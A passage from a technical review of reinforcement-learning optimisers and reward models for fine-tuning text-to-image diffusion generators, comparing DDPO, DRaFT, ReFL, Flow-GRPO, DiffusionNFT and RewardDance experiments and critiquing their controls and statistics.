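The target is the true velocity for that image and noise, and v and v_old are the new and old networks' predictions of it. The constant k controls the size of the change. Zheng and colleagues write it as β, but it is not the strength of a KL penalty. With k = 1, v⁺ is v, and v⁻ is the reflection of v through v_old. Pulling v⁻ towards bad images therefore pushes v away from them.

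Suppose that a noisy picture could come equally from good images (r = 1), with an average velocity of 3, or from bad ones (r = 0), with an average velocity of 1. The old prediction is 2. With k = 1, the loss is smallest at v = 3, the velocity of the good images. In general, with unlimited data and network capacity, the minimum is at:

v = v_old + (2a/k) × (v_good − v_old)

Here v_good is the average velocity for the good part, and a is the average of r over the finished images that the noisy picture could have come from. In the example, a is 0.5.

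This result determines the direction of the change more reliably than its size. The new velocity matches the good part only if k = 2a, but k is constant while a varies between noisy pictures. Zheng and colleagues use k = 1, or k = 0.1 for faster progress. With k = 0.1, the minimum in the example is at v = 12, far beyond the good images. Each round makes only a limited number of small updates before the generator produces new images, so the network moves towards the minimum without reaching it.

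The loss also has no KL penalty towards the original base model. It ties each round to the generator that made the latest images, and that generator changes during training. If r stayed the same for each image and every round reached its good part, ten rounds would multiply an image's probability by r¹⁰ before renormalising, and further rounds would concentrate the distribution on the images with the highest rewards.

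Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT for their Arena models, and *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts it to generators that predict an average velocity.

The table compares the methods under their own assumptions.

| Method | Exact in theory | Approximate in practice | Needed from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted training | Optimum, if the likelihood were known | A bound replaces the likelihood | Scores that give positive weights |
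| DDPO | Step probabilities, and the average gradient on new images | Reused images, clipping | Scores |
| DPOK | As for DDPO, plus the KL for each step | The penalty is a bound, and its gradient lacks a term | Scores |
| DRaFT | Gradient through all steps | Short versions ignore the earlier steps | Gradients |
| ReFL | Gradient of a one-step prediction | The prediction replaces the finished image | Gradients |
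| Adjoint Matching | Optimum, with a memoryless sampler | Finite steps, noise cut off near the start | Gradients |
| Flow-GRPO | Step probabilities and the KL for each step | Few steps, group scaling, clipping | Scores |
| DiffusionNFT | Direction of improvement, with unlimited data and capacity | Real networks, size of the change | Scores |

### The reward and what people want

Every result in the table concerns the reward that the optimiser receives, and none of them mentions people. Suppose the reward is the true quality q plus an error e. The optimum is then:

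p*(x) = p_base(x) × exp(q(x)/β) × exp(e(x)/β) / Z

The optimal generator amplifies errors in the reward as strongly as real differences in quality. At β = 0.1, if the reward model overrates an image by 0.2, optimisation multiplies that image's probability by a factor 7.4 times as large as the factor for an equally good image with an accurate reward.

Take the last section's example of a disliked texture in one of every 10,000 base-model images. Give it a reward of 1.5, give good images (10% of the total) a reward of 1, and give all others 0. A perfect optimiser would produce the following:

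| Generator | Good images | Images with the texture | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 45% | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 1.06 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 1.48 |

The reward rises at every stage, while the share of good images rises and then collapses. No part of the optimiser has failed.

Even when the reward model has no errors, the optimal generator depends on β, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't determine which β to use. In the example of the two green dogs, image A's reward is 1.1 higher than image B's because 75% of people prefer A. If the base model is equally likely to make either, the optimal generator at β = 1 makes A three times as often as B, the same ratio as the votes. At β = 0.1, it makes A about 60,000 times as often, so the quarter of people who prefer B almost never see it.

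### Direct preference methods

The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. If a generator is optimal for some reward, its probabilities reveal the difference in reward between two images for the same prompt:

r(A) − r(B) = β × {ln[p(A)/p_base(A)] − ln[p(B)/p_base(B)]}

The unknown Z is the same for both images, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Direct preference optimisation puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the generator on the labelled pairs. This requires the generator's probabilities, which can be computed exactly for a language model but not for a diffusion model. Zheng and colleagues point out that Diffusion-DPO, the version for image generators, needs further approximations of both the likelihood and the loss.

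Without a separate reward model, developers also can't test the reward before changing the generator. The only reward is the one implied by the tuned generator, and if that reward ranks new pairs badly, the cause could be the labels, the training or the approximate likelihood.

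## Controlled experiments with a fixed reward

How well real optimisers work is a matter for experiment, and the cleanest experiments use a rule-based reward.

File size is the standard example. To train for small files, Black and colleagues set the reward to minus the size of the JPEG in kilobytes, so a 60 kB image scores −60 and a 20 kB image scores −20. To train for large files, they drop the minus sign. Small files are possible, since a plain grey square compresses to almost nothing. If the files are still large after training for small ones, the fault lies with the optimiser or how the experimenters ran it, because the experiment uses no labels or reward model.

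To compare two optimisers, experimenters also have to keep several things equal:

- The base model, because a generator that already tends to make plain pictures has a head start.
- The prompts, because it is easier to raise the reward on ten prompts than on ten thousand.
- The number of reward queries (images that the reward scores), because more attempts usually lead to a higher reward.
- The tuning effort, because researchers know their own method best and may run a rival with poor settings.
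- The number of random seeds, because training involves chance and a single run may simply be lucky.

Any KL penalty should match too, since it lowers the reward by design.

### DDPO against reward-weighted regression

Black and colleagues started every run from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The two file-size tasks used the names of 398 animals as prompts. A third task used the names of 45 common animals, with the LAION aesthetics predictor as the reward.

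"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" compares two versions of DDPO with two versions of reward-weighted regression, the paper's name for reward-weighted training over several rounds. One version of DDPO makes a single update from each batch of new images, and the other makes four. One version of reward-weighted regression uses exponential weights, and the other trains only on the top tenth of images for each prompt.

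Black and colleagues plot reward against the number of reward queries, because scoring images is often the limiting factor in practice. Both versions of DDPO beat both versions of reward-weighted regression on all three tasks. The DDPO version with four updates per batch did slightly better than the other, and the two weighting schemes for reward-weighted regression did about equally well. Black and colleagues report that DDPO learned strategies they had not specified. It removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left to make files small, and added fine noise and sharp edges to make them large.

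Methods given the same number of reward queries can still receive different amounts of training. DDPO learns from all 50 denoising steps of every image, so it trains on 2.5 million steps from 50,000 images. With the same number of images, reward-weighted regression made 2,000 updates on 128 examples each. If each example was one image at one noise level, as in ordinary training, it trained on 256,000 steps, about a tenth as many. Both methods took about four hours to process 50,000 images, but they ran on different hardware. The experiment therefore shows that DDPO uses reward queries more efficiently, but leaves open whether the same is true of computation.

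All four optimisers also used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update. That rate may suit one method but be too high or too low for another, so the four may not have been equally well tuned.

### Separating fresh images from the algorithm

In the main comparison, DDPO and reward-weighted regression differed in both their update rule and how often they collected new images. DDPO collected 256 images per round and reward-weighted regression collected 10,000, so after 50,000 reward queries DDPO had replaced its images about 195 times and reward-weighted regression five times. Newer images better reflect what the current generator produces, which might explain DDPO's lead even if its gradient gave no advantage.

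Black and colleagues tested this by varying the number of images per round in reward-weighted regression. More frequent rounds helped up to a point and then made the results worse. The method didn't reach DDPO's final reward at any setting, so fresh images alone don't explain the gap.

However, the number of updates per round stayed the same, so more rounds also meant more training. If each round had 400 updates, as in the main experiment, each image was used about five times in a round of 10,000 images and about 50 times in a round of 1,000. This repetition may be why very frequent rounds did worse. A version with fewer updates in the smaller rounds might have come closer to DDPO.

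The results also depended on how training handled classifier-free guidance. With this technique, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice at each denoising step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that images follow the prompt more closely. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction that uses the prompt, the results deteriorated quickly after the first round. They suspect that each update upset the balance between the two predictions. Training on the combined prediction fixed the problem. It made no difference in a single round of reward-weighted regression but was essential in later rounds.

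### A faulty aesthetic reward

The original aesthetic results contained an error. In the GitHub discussion *reproducing the aesthetic experiment*, seashell123 (2023) reported that the reward in a new run started at 5.5, although the published curve ended at 5.1. Kevin Black replied that he had found the same inconsistency and traced it to the Google chips used in the study, which multiply numbers at reduced precision. This distorted the CLIP features that the aesthetics predictor relies on, so the predictor gave an ugly meme about the same score as a beautiful painting.

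The original experiment therefore doesn't show whether DDPO makes images more attractive. But the comparison between optimisers is still informative, because all of them were applied to the same faulty score and DDPO raised it most. The file-size results are unaffected because they don't use CLIP.

Black later re-ran the experiment and gave the corrected results to Clark and colleagues, who report that DDPO reaches an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. Black also fixed an error in how the public code combined gradients, and the reward seemed to improve again. Bugs like this can make an optimiser look weaker than it is, so it is worth checking that a rival method reproduces its published result before comparing anything with it.

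### Guidance and unseen prompts

Universal guidance is used to raise a reward without training the generator. At each denoising step, it predicts the finished image, computes how the reward would change if that image changed slightly, and adjusts the noisy image to increase the reward. Black and colleagues compared it with DDPO on the aesthetic reward.

| Method | Average aesthetic score | Standard error |
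|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.95 | 0.03 |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 | 0.05 |
| DDPO after 20,000 reward queries | 6.63 | 0.03 |

DDPO's lead over guidance is about eight standard errors, so it isn't due to the particular images sampled. But all 50 images per method came from a single prompt, "wolf", so the standard errors don't measure how the lead varies between prompts. Black and colleagues tested only one prompt because guidance took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for normal generation. They also ran guidance with the settings recommended for transferring an artistic style, which may not be best for raising an aesthetic score.

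"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" tested whether DDPO's gains extend beyond the training prompts. After training on 45 animals, the model was evaluated by aesthetic score on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and coffee cups. The improvement carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects.

Another experiment used prompts that combined 45 animals with three activities, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The base model never drew a dolphin on a bike, so training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, with no successes to reward. Black and colleagues report that such prompts improved only because the generator learned from other prompts. The formula for the optimum in the last section misses this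 effect because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them.

Unwanted changes can spread in the same way. Clark and colleagues found that a generator trained on human preference rewards sometimes made detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

### Optimisers that use the reward's gradient

Clark and colleagues also trained a generator to make compressible images, but DRaFT needs a reward with a gradient, so they did not use file size. They compressed each image by a fixed factor of four, restored it, and set the reward to minus the squared distance between the original and the restored version, so images that compression damaged less scored higher. Black and colleagues rewarded smaller files. Both rewards favour plain images, but the scores cannot be converted into each other, so the results cannot be compared.

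DRaFT and DDPO can be compared on the aesthetic reward because both groups used the same predictor and the same 45 prompts. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. However, DRaFT trained a small set of added weights with a learning rate of 0.0004, while DDPO trained the main denoising network at 0.00001, and the two used different strengths of classifier-free guidance. These differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 200, so DRaFT has a real advantage when a gradient is available.

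Clark and colleagues then varied how many denoising steps the gradient passes through, with HPSv2 as a frozen reward. They trained each version for 10,000 updates.

| Method | Average HPSv2 reward |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT, last 30 steps | 0.312 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| DRaFT, last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 0.347 |
| DRaFT, last step with reduced variance | 0.354 |
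| ReFL | 0.343 |

The full gradient, which runs through all 50 steps, is the only exact one and takes the most computation per update, yet it gave the smallest improvement. Clark and colleagues suspect that this is because gradients grow over the long chain of steps. All versions used the same settings, which put the 50-step version at a disadvantage. In a separate test, a much tighter limit on the size of the gradient helped it substantially, but it still did worse than the one-step version, which did about equally well with any limit.

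### People as judges of the optimiser

Xu and colleagues optimised Stable Diffusion v1.4 in several ways against the same frozen reward, ImageReward. They then had people rank the results, because a rising HPSv2 score doesn't show that people like the images better.

Xu and colleagues compared their optimiser, ReFL, with three other methods. Reward weighting comes from Lee and colleagues. RAFT has the generator make images and trains it on those with the highest reward, over several rounds. Dataset filtering labels the disliked images "Weird image" in the training data, so that the generator learns to tell them apart from the good ones. All four methods used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. The evaluation used 466 prompts from real users and 90 difficult prompts from a benchmark.

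| Method | Win rate over the base model, user prompts | Win rate over the base model, benchmark prompts | ReFL's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% | – |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% | 52% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% | 60% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% | 67% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% | 33.0% | 76% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% | 85% |

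With 466 prompts, chance can shift a win rate by four or five percentage points. ReFL's lead over the base model is larger than that, but its 52% win rate against dataset filtering is within that margin, so the two methods may be equally good. With 90 benchmark prompts, the margin is about ten points, so ReFL's 58.5% win rate would not be convincing by itself.

Xu and colleagues had a stake in this result because they developed both ReFL and ImageReward. They write that the evaluation followed the procedure of their earlier comparison of generators, in which the researchers themselves ranked the images. If they did so here too, knowing which method made each image could have biased their rankings. They also had more practice with ReFL than with its rivals, and shared settings don't remove that advantage.

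Xu and colleagues suggest that reward weighting did worse because it still trains on poor images, though with a smaller weight. They suggest that RAFT did worse because it overfits over several rounds and is limited by the quality of the images it learns from. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately.

RAFT's decline might also have a technical cause. Its images were about as good as the base model's after one round and much worse after two or three. Black and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained only the prediction that uses the prompt. If Xu and colleagues trained RAFT that way, part of the decline may come from classifier-free guidance rather than from RAFT itself.

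Human judges can show whether a higher reward produces better images, which a reward curve can't, but relying on them makes it harder to tell what went wrong. Reward weighting's 39.5% win rate could mean that the method failed to raise the reward, which would be a failure of the optimiser, or that the reward rose while the images got worse, which would suggest a problem with ImageReward. We can't tell which from the published comparison because it reports wins and win rates but not the reward each method reached. Measuring both reward and human preference on the same images would distinguish the two cases.

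### DDPO against DPOK

DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, uses the same gradient as DDPO and adds a KL penalty. Black and colleagues compared the two on four prompts: "a green colored rabbit", "four wolves in the park", "a dog and a cat" and "a dog on the moon". Both methods started from Stable Diffusion v1.5, trained a small set of added weights and used ImageReward as the reward. DDPO scored higher on both ImageReward and the LAION aesthetics predictor for all four prompts.

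Black and colleagues took DPOK's scores from the paper by Fan and colleagues rather than running DPOK, and that paper reports them only after 20,000 reward queries. DPOK also had a KL penalty that kept it close to the base model, while DDPO had none. Black and colleagues kept their own settings, except that they raised the learning rate when they found that the added weights needed it.

DPOK probably also had an advantage because Fan and colleagues trained a separate generator for each prompt, while Black and colleagues trained one for all four. If each DPOK generator had 20,000 reward queries, DDPO had only about 5,000 per prompt.

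DDPO as a whole reached a higher reward than DPOK, but this comparison doesn't show which part of the method was responsible. Running DDPO with the penalty, or DPOK without it, would measure how much of the gap comes from the penalty.

Four prompts, or even 400, are also far fewer than a commercial generator has to handle. *PRDP* (2024), which proposes a rival optimiser, reports that DDPO is stable on about 400 prompts but becomes unstable on much larger sets. The likely reason is that DDPO keeps a running average of the reward for each prompt, which helps it distinguish a high reward for a good image from a high reward for an easy prompt. In a very large set, the same prompt rarely comes up again, so DDPO has to use one average for all prompts. When *PRDP* removed the separate averages, DDPO was unstable even on 45 prompts. A ranking of optimisers on a few animal prompts may therefore not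 hold at full scale.

### Text rendering and object counts

Since 2025, many comparisons have used checkable rewards that are closer to what users want. Two of the most common measure whether an image contains the right number of objects and whether it shows the right text. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) gives these formulas:

count reward = 1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

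text reward = max(1 − edit distance / characters requested, 0)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text. An image with three dogs instead of four gets a count reward of 0.75, and a sign that reads "HELO" instead of "HELLO" gets a text reward of 0.8. This partial credit lets the optimiser learn from images that are only partly correct.

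Like GenEval's object detector, the network that reads the text can make mistakes. A generator can therefore earn a higher reward by making letters that this network recognises more easily, without making them more legible to people.

Many of these studies use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the base model, but that alone does not make their published scores comparable. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a GenEval score of 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after 5,600 training steps and 0.97 for a variant called TempFlow-GRPO after 3,800. It warns that comparisons between these scores are only indicative because they come from separate papers with different evaluation conditions.

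The strength of the KL penalty alone can change a score by more than 0.02. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Flow-GRPO reached a text accuracy of 0.91 without a penalty and 0.80 with one. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling* used a penalty strength of 0.001 for GenEval, chosen "after careful tuning", while Liu and colleagues used 0.04 for Flow-GRPO. The two samplers add noise differently, so the effective difference may be less than 40-fold, but a higher score could still come from a weaker penalty.

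The better studies run all the methods themselves. *Precise* (2026) keeps Flow-GRPO's prompts and training recipe and changes only the sampler and exploration setting, so any difference in reward has few possible causes. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) matches the base models, prompts, reward models, sampling settings and number of updates. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) first checks its Flow-GRPO baseline, which reached a PickScore of 23.43, close to the 23.31 in the survey's table. Bad tuning of Flow-GRPO is therefore unlikely to explain the new method's lead.

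*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest speed-up. The method adds fresh noise to finished images, as ordinary training does, and uses the reward to correct what the network learns to predict. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it matched Flow-GRPO's highest reward with 50 times fewer training steps on GenEval and 48 times fewer on text rendering, both checkable rewards, and 34 times fewer on PickScore, a learned reward. Each step also took slightly less computation. Unequal tuning is unlikely to fully explain gaps this large.

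Smaller differences can depend on how the experimenters measure speed. *FewStepRL* (2026) compares optimisers for generators that make an image in only a few steps. Two of the optimisers build on DiffusionNFT, two on AWM, which weights the usual training loss by reward, and one on Flow-GRPO's comparisons within groups. All of them started from a text accuracy of 0.498.

| Optimiser | Seconds per iteration | Text accuracy after 100 iterations | Text accuracy after 200 iterations | Hours to reach 0.85 |
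|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlowNFT | 483 | 0.850 | 0.934 | 13.4 |
| DMDAWM | 342 | 0.820 | 0.936 | 14.3 |
| DMDNFT | 346 | 0.829 | 0.897 | 14.4 |
| MeanFlowAWM | 496 | 0.661 | 0.802 | Not within 200 iterations |
| FewStepGRPO | 451 | 0.645 | 0.776 | Not within 200 iterations |

MeanFlowNFT clearly reached an accuracy of 0.85 in the fewest iterations, 100 against 150 for DMDAWM. The two took almost the same number of hours, because each DMDAWM iteration is faster. These times are imprecise, since the accuracies in the comparison are 50 iterations apart. DMDAWM's accuracy was 0.820 after 100 iterations and 0.902 after 150, so it probably passed 0.85 after about 118 iterations, or 11.2 hours, which would make it faster than MeanFlowNFT. The slow progress of MeanFlowAWM and FewStepGRPO is a more reliable result, because it appears in both iterations and hours.

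Text accuracy also has no gradient, so it can't be used to test optimisers that need one, such as a sixth method in *FewStepRL*. Experiments with fixed rewards of this kind can't show how such methods compare with the others on rewards that do have gradients.

### Equal rewards, different images

Two optimisers can reach the same reward and still produce very different generators. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) compared DDPO with their own variants, which train different parts of the denoising chain in turn. They fine-tuned a face generator on Black and colleagues' three rewards, with three random seeds, and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains.

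| Generator | Average aesthetic score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.11 | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 |
| HRF (training in preset stages) | 5.18 | 9.89 |
| HRF-D (training in automatically chosen stages) | 5.41 | 9.59 |

DDPO gained the most reward but lost more than half of the variety. HRF kept almost all of the variety, which is unsurprising because it barely raised the reward. HRF-D is more informative because it achieved about two thirds of DDPO's gain while keeping most of the variety. Barceló and colleagues aimed for similar rewards in all their runs, but stopping DDPO at a reward of 5.41 would have made the comparison fairer. They also call for shared benchmarks with specified base models and tasks.

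*Finite Difference Flow Optimization* compares images from its new method with images from Flow-GRPO at about the same reward, and finds that Flow-GRPO's style had drifted further. The researchers judged this themselves and acknowledge that the judgement is subjective.

*FewStepRL* measured other scores at the first saved version of each generator with a text accuracy above 0.82. The HPSv3 score had fallen from 12.86 to 10.64 with MeanFlowNFT and to 7.58 with DMDNFT, although their text accuracies were similar (0.850 and 0.829). It fell furthest with DMDAWM, to 5.05, but that generator had also trained for longer. Its text accuracy after 100 iterations was 0.820, just missing the threshold, so its HPSv3 score was measured at iteration 200, when its text accuracy was 0.936.

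Side effects also depend on the base model. *Flow-Map GRPO* trained two generators on text accuracy alone. Text accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.85 in the first and from 0.49 to 0.89 in the second, but the average ImageReward score rose from 0.39 to 0.54 in the first and fell from 0.58 to 0.35 in the second. Testing only one generator would have suggested that training on text accuracy either improves or harms images in general, depending on which was chosen.

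Mao and colleagues had people judge images from a generator trained in this way. Flow-GRPO raised the text accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.58 to 0.91, so the optimisation worked. But the judges rated its images below the base model's on aesthetics and quality, which the reward did not measure. Mao and colleagues' own method also reached 0.91, and judges preferred its images on aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO. That method added a second reward for similarity to reference images, so the difference can't be credited to a better optimiser.

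## Controlled experiments that change only the reward model

To test the reward model, experimenters keep the base model, prompts, optimiser and settings the same and change only the reward model between runs. If the finished generators differ by more than chance, the reward models are the likely cause. *RubricRL* (2025), for example, compares several reward functions using the same training framework and settings.

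It is harder to keep the amount of optimisation equal, because the effect of a KL penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Rescaling the rewards within each group of images, as Flow-GRPO does, largely solves this.

As in selection tests, the final judge must be independent of the rewards under test. Even then, the comparison cannot reveal a fault that all the reward models share. For example, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that commonly used reward models each have their own biases, but all fail to detect malformed structures in images.

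### Five sizes of reward model

The most systematic experiment of this kind comes from ByteDance, where Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025, *RewardDance*) trained five reward models with between 1 and 26 billion parameters, all based on the vision-language model InternVL. Each reward model takes a prompt and two images as input, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether one image is better than the other.

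The researchers used ReFL with each reward model to optimise two generators, the openly available FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0. People then scored the images out of 100 by checking whether they showed the key elements of 240 prompts. In a separate test on Seedream, the researchers used the reward models to guide a search at generation time, without any training. The search follows several denoising paths and keeps the most promising ones.

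In the table, familiar data means 2,500 pairs held out from the reward models' training set, and unfamiliar data means more than 4,000 pairs from public datasets, including ImageReward's.

| Reward model | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | FLUX.1-dev, trained | Seedream 3.0, trained | Seedream 3.0, search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
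| 1 billion | 64.70% | 69.10% | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2 billion | 69.36% | 69.59% | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.37% | 71.92% | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | 74.92% | 71.94% | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26 billion | 78.44% | 80.90% | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

The choice of reward model made a difference of 9.9 points for Seedream but only 2.9 for FLUX. Wu and colleagues give no error bars. If each of the 240 prompts were scored as either right or wrong, the standard error of a single score would be almost three points. The true error is probably smaller, because most prompts contain several elements, but the four highest FLUX scores are still too close to rank with confidence. Seedream's rise is much too large to be explained by chance in which prompts were chosen.

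With the two smallest reward models, searching worked at least as well as training. With the larger ones, training worked better, by as much as 4.3 points at 26 billion parameters. A weak reward model may therefore be good enough to choose between images but not to train on, although the two methods differed by a point or less with the smallest models.

The reward model's format and training also mattered. Wu and colleagues tested a conventional 8-billion-parameter version that scores one image at a time through an added scoring layer. FLUX reached 70.8 with this version and 73.0 with the version that compares images, a gain almost as large as that from increasing the reward model from 1 to 8 billion parameters. For Seedream, the same change in format raised the score by only 0.9 points. Training the 8-billion-parameter reward model on written explanations as well as verdicts added another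 2.0 points for Seedream.

Changing the reward model may also have changed the reference images. Before training, the reward model picks the best of several images from the base model as references, and new images have to beat them. In a separate test, Seedream scored 83.6 with the two best of 16 images as references and 80.6 with the two worst. Some of the larger reward models' advantage may therefore come from choosing better references.

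### Does preference accuracy predict the result?

The 4-billion-parameter reward model was less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter one on familiar data, but Seedream scored 4.2 points higher when trained with the larger model. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar data predicts training results better than accuracy on familiar data does. Spearman correlations calculated from their table support this conclusion for only one of the two generators.

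| Generator | Correlation with accuracy on familiar data | Correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 1.0 | 0.9 |

With five reward models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.9. FLUX's reversal depends on a difference of 0.2 points between the 2-billion and 4-billion reward models, which could easily be chance. The perfect correlation for Seedream is just as fragile, because the accuracies of the 4-billion and 8-billion models on unfamiliar data differ by only 0.02 percentage points, or about one pair in 4,000. If one or two more pairs had gone the other way, both correlations for Seedream would be 0.9. Ordinary correlations, which use the scores instead of the ranks, show the same split. Accuracy on unfamiliar data has the higher correlation for Seedream (0.89 against 0.82) and the lower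 one for FLUX (0.75 against 0.88).

Parameter count also has a perfect rank correlation with Seedream's results. Anything that improves steadily with size would predict them equally well, so the experiment does not show that accuracy on unfamiliar data is the reason. Separating the effects of size and accuracy would require more reward models, of the same size but with different accuracies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a study of language models, compares the benchmark ranks of 20 reward models with their results in best-of-16 selection. With 20 models, a rank correlation of about 0.45 is unlikely to be due to chance, while with five, even 0.9 does not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

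Other experiments show that reward models with similar accuracy can give different results. Wang and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train three generators, each with three rewards. The first was RationalRewards, their critique-writing model, which scores 64.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The second was Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model with no preference training that is almost as accurate, at 64.1%. The third, MultiReward, combines older scores such as PickScore and HPSv2.

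On UniGenBench++, a test of prompt following with ten categories, the reported overall score for FLUX.1-dev was 70.3 with RationalRewards and 66.5 with Qwen3-VL-32B. However, the overall scores are not consistent with the category scores. The overall score equals the average of the ten categories for the untrained generators, but it is 0.6 to 4.8 points higher than that average for seven of the nine trained versions. The table therefore gives the category averages.

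| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.7 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 |

RationalRewards still comes first for all three generators, by 1.5 to 3.3 points. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark measures accuracy on direct comparisons of two images, while DiffusionNFT needs a separate score for each image. General-purpose models are often much worse at scoring images separately than at comparing them, as *AutoRubric-T2I* found for a smaller model from the same family, whereas RationalRewards was trained to do both.

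Reward models that differ in accuracy can also produce almost equal generators. In an image-editing experiment, Bai and colleagues trained the same generator twice under identical settings, once with their 9-billion-parameter reward model and once with EditScore-72B. Their model was more accurate on every reward benchmark they reported, for example 71.3% to 65.2% on one and 58.2% to 53.3% on another. But the trained generators scored 4.52 and 4.51 on the editing test ImgEdit. The generator had already scored 4.30 before training, so it may have been close to its limit on that test, and a harder test might have separated the two reward models.

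A reward that closely matches the final test does not guarantee the best result. In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence. They trained it on prompts from the benchmark T2I-CompBench with five different rewards, one of which was the benchmark's own scoring tools, and tested it on unfamiliar prompts from GenEval. They ran the experiment with both GRPO, which compares images within a group as Flow-GRPO does, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which used pairs ranked by the reward.

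| Reward | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Human Preference Score | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| T2I-CompBench's scoring tools | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |
| Fine-tuned vision-language judge | 53.1 | 55.1 | – | – |

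On T2I-CompBench, using the benchmark's own tools as the reward gave the best result under DPO but only the third best under GRPO. Overall, the rankings of the rewards on this benchmark were almost uncorrelated between the two optimisers (rank correlation −0.1). UnifiedReward had the worst result on T2I-CompBench under GRPO but the best on GenEval under both optimisers.

Tong and colleagues suggest that a reward model that generalises well may help the generator generalise too, which is similar to the conclusion in *RewardDance*. They measured how well the reward models generalise by having them pick the best of four images for GenEval prompts, but they compared only three reward models this way. This measure is also closer to the outcome than ordinary accuracy is, because it uses the same benchmark as the final test.

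A reward model's accuracy seems to predict the results of selection better than those of training. Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 for selection, but training shifts the generator's output away from the images on which accuracy was measured.

### Reward variance as a sign of robustness

Wu and colleagues also argue that large reward models resist reward hacking. Their evidence is the variance of the reward during training, calculated over windows of 1,000 iterations. The variance shrank early with the 1-billion- and 2-billion-parameter reward models but remained high late in training with the 26-billion-parameter model. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has settled on uniform, high-scoring images, and high variance as a sign that it is still exploring.

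This interpretation has a problem because the reward is a probability. If its average is m, its variance cannot exceed m(1 − m), which is 0.25 for an average of 0.5 but only 0.05 for an average of 0.95. A small reward model that gives high scores to nearly every new image will therefore show low variance even if the images are varied and good. Low variance may mean that the generator has exploited the reward model, or only that the reward model doesn't distinguish good images from excellent ones. High variance can also be misleading, because a reward made of random numbers would keep its variance throughout training but provide no useful training signal.

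The formula for the optimal generator shows when variance is useful. Consider the base model's images for one prompt, with reward r and true quality q. As the KL penalty's strength β comes down from a very high value, average quality at first changes at this rate:

change in average quality per unit of 1/β = correlation of r and q × standard deviation of r × standard deviation of q

A larger spread in the reward speeds up improvement only if the reward correlates with quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 gives an improvement rate of 0.10. A reward with twice the spread but a correlation of 0.2 gives only 0.08. Optimisers that divide by the group's standard deviation remove most of the effect of spread, so the correlation matters most.

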